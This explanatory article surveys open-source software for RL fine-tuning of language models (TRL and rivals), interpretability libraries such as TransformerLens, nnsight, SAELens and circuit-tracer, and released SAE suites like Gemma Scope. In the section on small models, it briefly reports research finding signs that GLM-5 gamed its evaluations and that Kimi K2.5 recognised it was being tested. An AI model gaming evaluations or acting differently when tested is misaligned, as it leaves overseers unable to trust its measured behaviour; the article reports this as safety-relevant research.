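Hugging Face released version 1.0 of TRL on March 31, 2026, more than six years after the library's first commit. TRL's PPO code largely followed *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted to make reinforcement learning practical and safe for real tasks. A more modest early demonstration of TRL took about two hours to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a sentiment classifier, according to Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, which records the run. People could thus use TRL without human preferences from early on. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* guide to version 0.3.1 likewise allows the score to come from a function, a model, human feedback or a mixture.

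By version 1.0, TRL offered more than 75 training methods and had 3 million downloads a month. The developers of Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular tools for fine-tuning models, had built directly on TRL's code, so TRL's maintainers could break both tools by renaming a setting or changing a default. Hugging Face says it discovered that other people already depended on TRL, though it had never decided to turn the research project into a dependable library.

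The maintainers' main lesson was to share less code between methods. If DPO and a similar method both need to load preference data, programmers would normally write that part once and have both use it, but this assumes that the two methods will keep needing the same thing. Hugging Face thinks that any shared code built around the original reward models would have become obsolete twice, first with DPO and then with GRPO.

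TRL therefore gives most methods their own nearly complete code. Large parts of its implementations of GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm, match almost line for line. Separate code lets the maintainers change one method without breaking the rest, but someone who fixes a mistake in one copy has to remember to fix the other copies too. The maintainers try to keep the copies as similar as possible to make this easier.

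The library's maintainers tried the textbook solution with Judges, a common interface for the different ways of evaluating a model's answers. Hardly anyone used it, because it didn't match how people ran their evaluations. The code is still in the library, mostly as a leftover. The maintainers now think they should have shipped the separate evaluation tools without a common interface.

TRL also has two layers. In the stable layer, changes that could break users' code come only with a new major version. The experimental layer has no such rule, so the maintainers can add a new method quickly and drop it if nobody wants it. They move a method to the stable layer when enough people use it to justify maintaining it. In March 2026 the maintainers had only an early design for asynchronous GRPO, which generates answers and trains at the same time instead of alternating. By early December, when TRL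 had reached version 1.19, asynchronous GRPO was in the stable layer. PPO, the algorithm that TRL began with, was in the experimental layer by June, according to Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation.

The layers exist because researchers publish far more methods than any library can maintain. Pan identified 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models. Only 37 of the methods reached any of the seven libraries, and those took a median of about 30 days. The maintainers publicly declined or redirected only 12 of the others. Pan found no link or citation to 1,500 of the remaining papers in the libraries' public discussions.

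TRL's maintainers are stricter than most. They declined or redirected 10 of the 18 TRL proposals Pan found for methods that no library has included. They judge demand partly by how many people ask for a method, which is a weak signal because the most requested method across all seven libraries drew just eight requests in 21 months.

### Which projects are still active

| Project | Started | Latest known activity | State in 2026 |
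|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's preference code | 2019 | Last change July 2023 | Archived |
| TRL | By early 2020 | Version 1.19, December 2026 | Active |
| trlX | October 2022 | Last change January 2024 | Abandoned |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 2023 | Test still listed in August 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenRLHF | August 2023 | Version 0.11.2, September 2026 | Active |
| torchtune | Late 2023 | Last release spring 2025 | Discontinued |
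| verl | 2024 | Version 0.9.1, autumn 2026 | Active |

OpenAI published its code alongside the 2019 paper but did not turn it into a maintained product. The *lm-human-preferences* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces OpenAI's notice that the code is an archive and may no longer work. The *PPO Trainer* page in Hugging Face's current TRL documentation still cites the code. The code's main legacy is the PPO code that TRL's developers modelled on it.

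The research group CarperAI built trlX for larger models than TRL could handle at the time. On the project's front page, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, CarperAI thanks TRL's founder, Leandro von Werra, for the library that first inspired trlX. The developers aimed at models of 70 billion parameters or more, according to Castricato (2023), who had led the CarperAI team but had moved on by the end of 2023. The last change to the code came on January 8, 2024. The library offered PPO and one other reinforcement learning algorithm but never DPO, which was then becoming the usual choice for open models. Either the team's change of leadership or the shift to DPO could explain why work stopped, since the two happened close together.

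*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) presented Microsoft's system of the same name as a cheap way to run the whole RLHF process, which few people outside large companies could then do. In August 2026 the front page of DeepSpeed, the larger training library it belongs to, still listed an automated test for DeepSpeed-Chat. This suggests that the developers have not formally dropped it, but is weak evidence that anyone trains with it. DeepSpeed itself remains active. The PyTorch Foundation hosts it, and OpenRLHF uses it for training.

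OpenRLHF and verl do well on large jobs because they spread the models over many GPUs and use specialised software to generate text. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), verl processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU on an internal task, and TRL processed 1,854. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 1,500 and 730. TRL's asynchronous GRPO became stable a year later, so the gap may have narrowed.

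The active libraries also differ in who develops them. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, maintains verl, but outsiders write much of it. Of the 27 code contributions that brought recent methods into verl, Pan found only one from somebody who had previously merged changes there. In TRL, such insiders made 13 of 23. No company backs OpenRLHF, where insiders made four of five. According to Enterprise DNA, a software directory, people who report a problem with OpenRLHF wait about 50 days on average for a first reply, which suggests that a few people do most of the maintenance.

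A library can be abandoned even when it has a company sponsor and many contributors. Torchtune, which came from the team behind PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, had more than 150 contributors. In 2025, its developers announced that they would stop active development and start a new product better suited to large-scale reinforcement learning and AI agents. In the announcement, *The future of torchtune*, ebsmothers wrote that users had loved its minimal abstraction and easily modified code. Hugging Face credits similar qualities for TRL's long life. TRL's design probably made it easier to adapt, but the library also needed maintainers who preferred adapting it to starting again.

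DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and an earlier Nvidia library inspired the design of verl, according to its developers. DeepSpeed-Chat may have few users left, but its solutions to practical problems saved verl's developers some work.

### Why downloads and stars mislead

It is tempting to judge these libraries by downloads or by stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like. TRL's maintainers published a comparison of nine libraries with version 1.0, and it includes these figures from March 2026:

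| Library | Downloads per month | GitHub stars | Last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3,000,000 | 17,800 | Same day |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 11 months earlier |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 | 1 week earlier |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | 3 months earlier |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | 1 day earlier |

The libraries rank very differently by stars than by downloads. LLaMA-Factory, a tool for fine-tuning many kinds of models, has by far the most stars but less than a hundredth of TRL's downloads. TRL has over 800 times as many downloads as OpenRLHF but less than twice as many stars.

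Torchtune was second in downloads months after its developers had stopped adding features. Automated systems reinstall packages each time they run, so an old program that nobody has looked at for a year can still add to the count. The date of the last change is also a poor guide to whether a library is still being developed. The same comparison lists a change to torchtune's code from a week earlier, probably for routine maintenance. It also describes GRPO for torchtune as "in development", although the developers had ruled out new features.

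TRL's own total includes many people who never chose TRL, because installing Unsloth or Axolotl normally installs TRL too, and LLaMA-Factory relies on it for some methods. The total therefore overstates the number of deliberate users, but those tools would stop working without TRL.

Download counts can also understate use. The figures come from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and exclude anyone who copies the code directly from GitHub. Verl's instructions for reproducing published experiments often point to an exact version on GitHub, so that later changes don't affect the results. OpenRLHF's 3,600 downloads look small for a library that Carnegie Mellon University used for teaching and a Hong Kong team used to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's training on small models.

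People seldom take back the GitHub stars they give a project, so star counts can stay high after development stops. Ecosyste.ms still listed about 4,600 stars for trlX in March 2025, 14 months after the library's last change. Papers can also keep listing or recommending libraries that are no longer maintained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a survey from April 2026, includes trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat among commonly used libraries. *torchtune*, a paper from May 2026, recommends torchtune as a practical foundation for research. Around the same time, Anai-Guo proposed deleting mentions of torchtune from another project's documentation because nobody was actively maintaining it, in *docs(finetuning): remove deprecated torchtune references in QLoRA and float8 sections*.

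TRL's maintainers compiled the comparison, which TRL leads in downloads. They rated each library's features with coloured marks and gave TRL the top mark for everything except training very large models. They acknowledge that some ratings are their own judgement and that TRL isn't the best choice for every purpose.

A better test is whether people name the library when they describe a model they have trained. Pan read the technical reports of 13 open models with at least 100 billion parameters. Four named one of the seven libraries in the study, but none named TRL, verl or OpenRLHF. Most of the other models used the developer's own software. However, ByteDance says it trained its reasoning model Seed-Thinking-v1.5 with verl. TRL therefore seems to matter mainly for smaller projects and for the tools built on it, which reports on the largest models would not show.

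### What people train with the libraries now

TRL's front page in December 2026 has examples of both newer and older uses. Its two GRPO examples train a small model on DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems, and check the answers with a program. The examples for DPO and for training a reward model use a version of UltraFeedback, the preference dataset from 2023. Hugging Face continues to develop both kinds of training. Version 1.4 made it easier to train models with GRPO on tasks that involve using tools, and added the DPO variant that the Tülu 3 developers had used.

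Developers use verl mainly for reasoning, coding and tool use, although its paper describes it as an RLHF framework. verl's front page lists 76 projects built with it, and only two of the descriptions mention human feedback. Most of the rest concern mathematics, programming, web search or the control of software. Developers add their own projects, so the list isn't a representative sample, but the imbalance is too large to be an accident. According to TRL's comparison, verl doesn't support training on preference pairs, and OpenRLHF supports only DPO. Someone with preference pairs to train on would therefore most likely use TRL or a tool built on it.

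The share of TRL's use that involves training on preferences is unknown, because most use is private. Commercial training helps alignment researchers in practice, whether or not it counts as alignment value itself. A company that pays someone to speed up text generation for a coding model also speeds up RLHF, because both use the same training loop. Researchers would lose little if TRL's maintainers removed PPO, because they could still use a reward model with GRPO.

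## Software libraries for looking inside models

Training libraries such as TRL work with a model's answers and the probabilities behind them. Interpretability researchers need to reach the activations in between, so that they can record them or change them while the model is running. Several free libraries do this or build on it:

| Library | Released | What researchers use it for |
|---|---|---|
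| TransformerLens | 2022 | Reading and changing activations, often in small models |
| nnsight | By 2024 | The same, with the option of using a shared remote service |
| SAELens | 2024 | Training SAEs and loading published ones |
| circuit-tracer | May 2025 | Tracing which latents led a model to its next word |
| interp-engine | August 2026 | Reading and changing activations in large models at high speed |

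TransformerLens is older than the SAE boom, and methods that don't involve SAEs now also use its main idea, the hook point.

### Changing one activation at a time

A hook point is a named place in a model where software can read or change activations. The researcher attaches a short function to it. When the computation reaches that place, the library passes the activation to the function and continues with whatever the function returns. If the function returns nothing and leaves the activation unchanged, the model runs as usual and the researcher has only read the activation.

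TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* shows how this works on GPT-2 small. One experiment disables an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, by setting the head's values to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss on one sentence from 3.999 to 4.117. The head therefore helped somewhat on that sentence, but the change in loss doesn't show what the head did.

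Activation patching is more informative, because the researcher replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. The notebook uses the same kind of sentence as the Alice and Bob test:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one word. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to the store and "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". In the corrupted prompt John gives the milk, so it should be "Mary".
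2. Run the clean prompt and cache (save) all the activations.
3. Choose a measure of the output. Here it is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary", where logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.
4. Run the corrupted prompt, but at one layer and one token substitute the saved activation from the clean run. Measure the output again.
5. Repeat this for every layer and every token, which takes about 200 runs for this sentence.

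The clean prompt gave a difference of 4.276, which makes "John" about 72 times as likely as "Mary". The corrupted prompt gave −2.738, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John". A simple formula puts each patched run on a scale between the two:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

| Run | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | −2.738 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt with one patch (invented result) | 2.000 | 0.68 |
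| Clean prompt | 4.276 | 1 |

A score near 1 means that the activation carries almost all the information the model needs to predict the right name. The prompts differ only in one name, so before the first layer, only patching that name's token can have any effect. The information stays at that token until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Patching narrows the search to a few heads in two layers, but it doesn't explain how those heads determine the name.

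Hooks can also cause mistakes that are hard to notice. They stay attached until the software removes them, so if an experiment crashes halfway, a leftover hook can keep altering later runs.

### From Garcon to TransformerLens

Neel Nanda modelled TransformerLens on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described in December 2021. Garcon's "probe points" worked much like hook points. It could handle models too large for a single GPU, and it kept them loaded on servers so researchers could start an experiment without waiting. The tool itself had only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied on Anthropic's other software, so outsiders could copy only the idea.

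Nanda later left Anthropic to do independent research and found plenty of open software for using or training models but very little for studying their internals. He explains on TransformerLens's front page that he wrote the library to fill this gap and to help people enter the field without a job at a large company. Anthropic had built Garcon for its largest models, but Nanda told newcomers that they could solve many important problems with a small model in an online notebook.

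Researchers were using TransformerLens to study circuits before the main SAE papers appeared. The library's front page lists ACDC, the algorithm that automated the search for circuits, as one of its projects.

TransformerLens has changed maintainers three times. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens* entry, which reproduces an older front page, names Joseph Bloom as Nanda's successor. In spring 2024 Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over. Meyer wrote in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many proposed changes had been waiting a long time for a reply. He and the volunteers dealt with all of them in his first month, merging about 30 contributions from about 20 people.

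Meyer was working part time and hoped to go full time for at least a year. piwheels lists 18 releases of *transformer-lens* from June to December 2024 but only seven in the first half of 2025. Meyer eventually had to step back, and Jonah Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026.

Meyer and Larson both came from commercial software rather than interpretability research, so their work on the library probably depends less on which method is popular. The handovers depended on personal contacts. Bloom raised the idea with Meyer in a chat, and Larson first heard about the library from Meyer, whom he had worked with on other projects. Development continued each time, but nothing guaranteed a successor.

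### Why version 3.0 stopped copying models

TransformerLens originally used its own implementation of the transformer, the design behind most language models. To add a model, a contributor had to fit its architecture and parameters into this implementation. Researchers could then run the same experiment on any supported model without changing the hook names. But each new architecture took a lot of work, and any small difference from the original model could produce wrong results.

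By version 2.0 the library supported about two dozen model families, and Meyer found that missing models were one of the most common complaints. He listed several possible solutions, including a general wrapper around the models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which most researchers use to load open models. He thought that probably none of these solutions would be final.

The TransformerLens maintainers eventually built a wrapper, TransformerBridge, which Larson (2026) announced on April 17 in *TransformerLens 3.0*. It runs the original Hugging Face model and uses an adapter to match the model's parts to standard hook points. Contributors now write one adapter for each architecture instead of rebuilding the architecture. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures, which cover about 9,000 models. Automatic tests compare the adapters' outputs with those of the original models,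 and Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters.

Most old code still runs with TransformerBridge, but it may produce different activations from the same model. The old interface, HookedTransformer, rearranged a model's parameters by default to make them easier to interpret. TransformerBridge does this only if the user turns on a compatibility mode. Its first version also lacked HookedTransformer's option for spreading a model over several GPUs.

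Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version, though as of April he had not made this official. Some developers have been slow to stop using it. Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server* page describes a newer tool that still loads models through HookedTransformer, which limits it to 249 model names. The same page shows that TransformerLens had reached version 3.6.0 by September, so the maintainers had released updates steadily since the handover.

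A wrapper also makes the library depend on Hugging Face's code. *nnterp* (2025) introduces a library that adds standard names to nnsight, which wraps models in a similar way. Its automatic tests caught a bug affecting Qwen and Llama models on the day Hugging Face released version 4.54 of Transformers. Without such tests, an update like this could break experiments or change their results without researchers noticing.

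Some models don't fit the TransformerLens design even when their internal layers are familiar. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which output one score instead of a probability for every possible next word. Many TransformerLens tools rely on those probabilities. The library keeps the standard interpretability techniques, but it required new hook code and a version of each technique adapted to a single score.

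### Running experiments on shared GPUs

nnsight has wrapped existing models from the start. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain that the library works with any network written in PyTorch. A researcher writes ordinary PyTorch commands, and before running them, nnsight converts them into an intervention graph, which records the activations to read, the calculations to do on them, and where to put the results.

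In one example, setting three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 reversed the meaning of the model's output from "truth" to "lie". The intervention took three lines of code.

Because the graph is separate from the model, nnsight can also send it to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for researchers, keeps large open models loaded and runs these graphs on them. The server returns only the values researchers request, which avoids sending huge numbers of activations over the internet. Several people can safely share one copy of a model. Garcon, by contrast, ran any code its users sent, so they all had to trust one another.

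In the developers' tests, NDIF was faster than a local machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more. A pilot programme gave researchers access to Llama 3.1 405B, which few university groups could run themselves. The service can't provide the internals of closed models such as Claude, and it needs ongoing funding for GPUs. The US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and others have supported the project.

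Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared the speed of four libraries on a local machine. Activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B took about a third of a second with each, so convenience matters more than speed for small experiments. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 6 for nnsight, probably because TransformerLens was converting the parameters to its own format.

### Training and testing SAEs with SAELens

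TransformerLens briefly included code for inserting SAEs into a model. Meyer removed it in version 2.0 and directed users to SAELens, which Bloom had developed with several colleagues. PyPI's *SAE Lens* page lists Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers.

SAELens can train a new SAE on activations from a chosen hook point or load a published one. For example, a user might load an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 2,304 activations per token at that point. The "encode" and "decode" functions run the two halves of the SAE separately.

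SAELens 6.0.0 came out on July 14, 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens* page, four months after Google DeepMind pulled back from SAE research. The release changed how the library trains and loads SAEs. According to the SAELens documentation, the SAEs also work with nnsight, Hugging Face's library or plain PyTorch, so people can keep using SAELens even if they stop using TransformerLens.

The maintainers have since added SynthSAEBench, which tests SAEs on artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds activations of 768 numbers from 16,384 known features. Some features tend to appear together, and some can appear only when a broader one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Researchers train an SAE with 4,096 latents on this data, which takes 15–20 minutes on one high-end GPU, and then compare each latent with the feature it matches best.

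The F1 score is high only if a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fires on most occurrences of its feature and rarely fires otherwise. The best SAE design scored about 0.88 out of 1. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The data consists entirely of features represented as directions, as SAE researchers assume, so the shortfall must come from the SAEs or their training.

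These scores can't be compared directly with the low recovery rates that Korznikov and colleagues found in their own artificial data, because those rates measure how many of the true features an SAE finds. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features its own latent, however well the individual latents perform.

A test with known answers and a short training time also suits automated research. Chanin had Claude try to improve SAEs on the benchmark by itself, and the F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). This result doesn't show whether the improved design also works better on real language models.

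Other researchers have reused the benchmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes 35 SAEs trained on the benchmark's data, plus three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one for comparison. But this is still SAE research, so it is weak evidence of lasting use.

### Tracing an answer back through latents

Circuit-tracer goes further than SAELens by showing how latents influence one another. It produces attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps that led a model to a particular next word. Anthropic researchers developed the method, and two participants in the company's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, led the work on an open version. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced its release on May 29.

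The library relies on transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what a model component computes. Here the components are MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe how the library builds and tests a graph:

1. It runs the prompt and uses the transcoders to express the work of each MLP as a small number of active latents. Whatever a transcoder fails to reproduce goes into a separate "error node".
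2. It holds the model's attention patterns and scaling factors fixed at their values for this prompt. The input to each latent is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier latents, the words of the prompt and the error nodes.
3. It works backwards from the most likely next words, calculates these contributions, and removes the weakest ones to make the graph readable.
4. The researcher labels the remaining latents, groups similar ones together, and changes their strengths to see whether the output changes as expected.

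In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" latent's input of 7 might be the sum of 6 from the word "Dallas", 2 from the word "state" and −1 from an error node. The graph would show an arrow for each contribution. A large contribution from error nodes would mean that the transcoders had missed something important.

Hanna and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 2 2B with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. The graph contained latents for Texas, which the prompt never mentioned. A similar prompt about Oakland activated latents for California. The researchers then multiplied the strengths of the Texas latents by −4 and raised the California latents to 10 times their original strength. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087.

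This is good evidence that the latents represent the two states in a form that later layers can use. It's weaker evidence about what normally happens in the model, because the changes were far larger than any ordinary variation. The method also explains only one prompt at a time, and because it holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

Circuit-tracer depends heavily on earlier tools. Its Gemma graphs can use transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope release, and people can create graphs on Neuronpedia without writing code. By default, the library reads a model's activations through HookedTransformer, the interface that Larson plans to remove. Its developers had added nnsight as an alternative by late 2025, but that version was slower and still experimental. They will need to finish the nnsight version or adapt the library to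 TransformerBridge if they want to use future versions of TransformerLens.

Later researchers have replaced some parts of the method and kept others. Lin and colleagues describe an extension by the research group OpenMOSS that addresses one of the main gaps by also breaking attention down into interpretable parts. The extension was available for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through ordinary MLP neurons, without using SAEs or transcoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a singular or plural verb to its subject. This fits with Cammarata's suggestion that neurons are easier to interpret than many researchers had thought. If the result holds for more complex behaviour, researchers could keep using attribution graphs without training a transcoder for every new model.

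### What large models required

Most of these libraries run models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is easy to modify but slow at generating text. Companies usually serve models with faster software such as vLLM, which processes tokens from many requests together. This makes hooks harder to write because the software has to track which activations belong to which request. Otherwise, an experiment on one conversation could alter another.

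*vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 post about a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, describes one solution. In a test that recorded activations at one layer while a 30-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 answers, the tool was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. TransformerLens kept up with its rivals in the earlier comparison, but that test involved patching a single batch of prompts rather than generating long answers.

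vLLM-Lens can also spread a model over several machines. It tested three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, in less than five minutes. In exchange for this speed, users can access only the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, so TransformerLens or nnsight is better for studying a single attention head.

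On August 31, Lin (2026) announced a library that combines vLLM's speed with a wider choice of activations, in *Introducing: interp-engine*. Its 34 standard hook points have the same names in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model. Throughput is the total work done in a given time, so an individual user gains less. In a side-by-side demonstration on the same model, interp-engine finished about 7 times as fast.

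Lin built interp-engine from scratch to run Neuronpedia. It supports circuit tracing and newer techniques such as the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The idea of the hook point has therefore lasted from Garcon until after the SAE boom, but developers have had to rebuild the code for it repeatedly as models have grown.

The developers checked more than 50 models against other interpretability software and found several cases where the other software was wrong. These checks may prove as valuable as the extra speed, because a hook that returns slightly incorrect activations may not raise an error, and the researcher may mistake the result for a discovery about the model.

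### Did easy tools keep researchers on small models?

TransformerLens made it easy to study small models, which may have discouraged researchers from moving to more capable ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers from an earlier survey. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available for part of that period.

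Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that researchers chose small models partly because of technical difficulties. They were introducing software to remove those difficulties, so they had a reason to emphasise this explanation. Small models are also cheaper and simpler to analyse, so many researchers would have chosen them whatever software was available.

Researchers also tend to reuse the models that earlier papers studied. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an experiment on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B because the original researchers had used those models. It loaded both through TransformerLens, as they had. But it also used TransformerLens to repeat the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, so in this case the library helped researchers go beyond the models in the original study.

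The same habit exists in research where TransformerLens had little influence. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed studies of what language models learn about syntax. BERT, a Google model from 2018, and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. The review attributes this to BERT being available early, performing well and suiting many research questions. TransformerLens mainly supports GPT-style models, so it can't explain BERT's popularity.

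Studying only small models can mean missing behaviour that matters for safety. The vLLM-Lens post cites work that found signs that GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, was gaming its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognised it was being tested. The researchers did not find the same behaviour in smaller models.

The available evidence suggests that easy tools reinforced a preference for small, old models, but that cost and habit would have produced much of it anyway. None of these studies tracks what happened after a library added support for a particular model. TransformerLens 3.0 makes such a study possible because it added thousands of models at once. If missing software was the main obstacle to studying these models, papers on them should become more common after April 2026, relative to papers on similarly sized models that the library already covered.

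## Released sets of trained sparse autoencoders

A library such as SAELens can load an SAE in a few lines of code, but someone has to train it first. A student with one good GPU can train an SAE for a single layer of a small model, but covering every layer of several models takes far more computing. Most researchers who need that coverage use a dictionary suite, a released collection of SAEs or transcoders covering many layers of one model family. The best known is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which both supporters and critics of SAEs have used in experiments.

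### Thresholds and penalties

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define their SAEs with two equations and a loss:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. W_enc and W_dec are large tables of learned numbers, and each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. The researcher sets the size of the sparsity penalty with λ.

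JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, θ. It keeps values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder's raw values for three latents are 0.4, 6 and −2, and every threshold is 1, JumpReLU keeps only the 6. ReLU, which the first SAEs used, removes only negative values, so it would also keep the 0.4, which may be noise.

The first SAEs also used a different penalty, the sum of the strengths, which training could lower by making the strengths too small. The term ‖f‖₀, usually called L0, is the number of active latents. In the example it is 1, and it would still be 1 if the 6 were a 60.

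Counting makes training harder, though. A small change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same, so the ordinary training procedure provides no direction for adjusting the threshold. DeepMind's researchers used an approximation that smooths out the jumps in the count. Another design, TopK, avoids thresholds by keeping a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token, say 50, whereas JumpReLU lets the number vary from token to token.

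### Why few groups can train a full suite

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024. It covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and three layers of the 27B model. In each layer of the two smaller models, the team trained SAEs on the attention head outputs, the MLP output, and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Most of the SAEs come in several versions with different numbers of active latents, which brings the total to more than 2,000 SAEs.

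The team used over 20% as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations.

The widest SAEs have about a million latents. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so each latent needs 2,304 parameters in the encoder and another 2,304 in the decoder. An SAE of this width therefore has about 4.8 billion parameters, more than Gemma 2 2B itself.

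The training data takes up more room than the SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens. For 8 billion tokens, the activations at one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. The team stored the activations because keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as recomputing them once. An SAE trains so quickly that the disks have to supply more than a gibibyte per second to keep up, so the team built servers that let several training jobs share the same data.

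Korznikov and colleagues used much less compute to train single SAEs. Each took about 12 hours on one A100, a high-end GPU, with 500 million tokens. At that rate, training 2,000 SAEs on 4 billion tokens each would take about 22 years on the same GPU. This estimate is crude because SAEs vary in size and can share activations, but it explains why an academic group might train a few SAEs and download the rest.

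A researcher needs only one SAE to study what Gemma 2 represents halfway through its computation, but needs an SAE or transcoder at every step to trace a computation from layer to layer. Lieberum and colleagues chose full coverage for this reason, and released the suite under a CC-BY-4.0 licence so that others could build on it.

### The second Gemma suite

The second suite covers ten Gemma 3 models, with a base and a chat version at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) reports that the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. The first suite needed about a fifth as much storage.

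The first Gemma Scope included transcoders only for the 2B model. The second has them for every layer of every model, which suits it to circuit tracing. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, also trained a version with a direct path from the MLP's input to its output:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

Part of an MLP's computation is approximately linear. W_skip handles that part, and the latents represent the rest. In experiments, adding W_skip reduced the error for a given number of active latents.

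For the two smallest model sizes, the team added cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent can contribute to the output of its own layer and later ones. Diagrams made with these need fewer latents to explain the same share of the model's behaviour. But the number of transcoder parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, because the decoder connects each layer to all later ones. This is probably why the team stopped at models with 1 billion parameters.

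The main change to the SAEs was Matryoshka training, which is meant to reduce a fault called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for dogs and another for golden retrievers. It can activate fewer latents by adding the dog direction to the golden retriever latent and leaving the dog latent off for golden retrievers. A researcher who relies on the dog latent to find dogs will then miss the golden retrievers.

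Matryoshka training also requires a small group of latents to reconstruct the activation by itself. In one set of SAEs for Gemma 4, the first 2,048 latents must do so, as must the first 16,384 and all 65,536. If the golden retriever latent isn't in the smallest group, the dog latent has to fire on golden retrievers too. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's own post, credits the technique with reducing absorption but not with eliminating it. Researchers outside the official project also trained Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 and the 1B Gemma 3 model and released them in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*.

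McDougall and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty as well. With the old penalty, a researcher had to try several values of λ to get the desired number of active latents. The new penalty includes the target, L*:

penalty = λ(2 / L*)(‖f‖₀ − L*)²

With a target of 50, the penalty is the same for an SAE that uses 60 latents as for one that uses 40. A second penalty discourages latents that fire very often, because these tend to be harder to interpret. A strong version eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

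The SAEs for chat models started as copies of the SAEs for the base models. The team then trained them further on Gemma's replies to prompts from two public datasets. One of these was OpenAssistant, which dates from the RLHF boom two years earlier.

On the *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* download page, Google recommends that users choosing among the many versions pick SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time.

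### Suites for Llama, Qwen and Gemma 4

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The team hoped to spare other researchers from training the same SAEs again. Most of the team, including He, were at Fudan University in Shanghai, so a university can lead such a project, although this one covered a single model.

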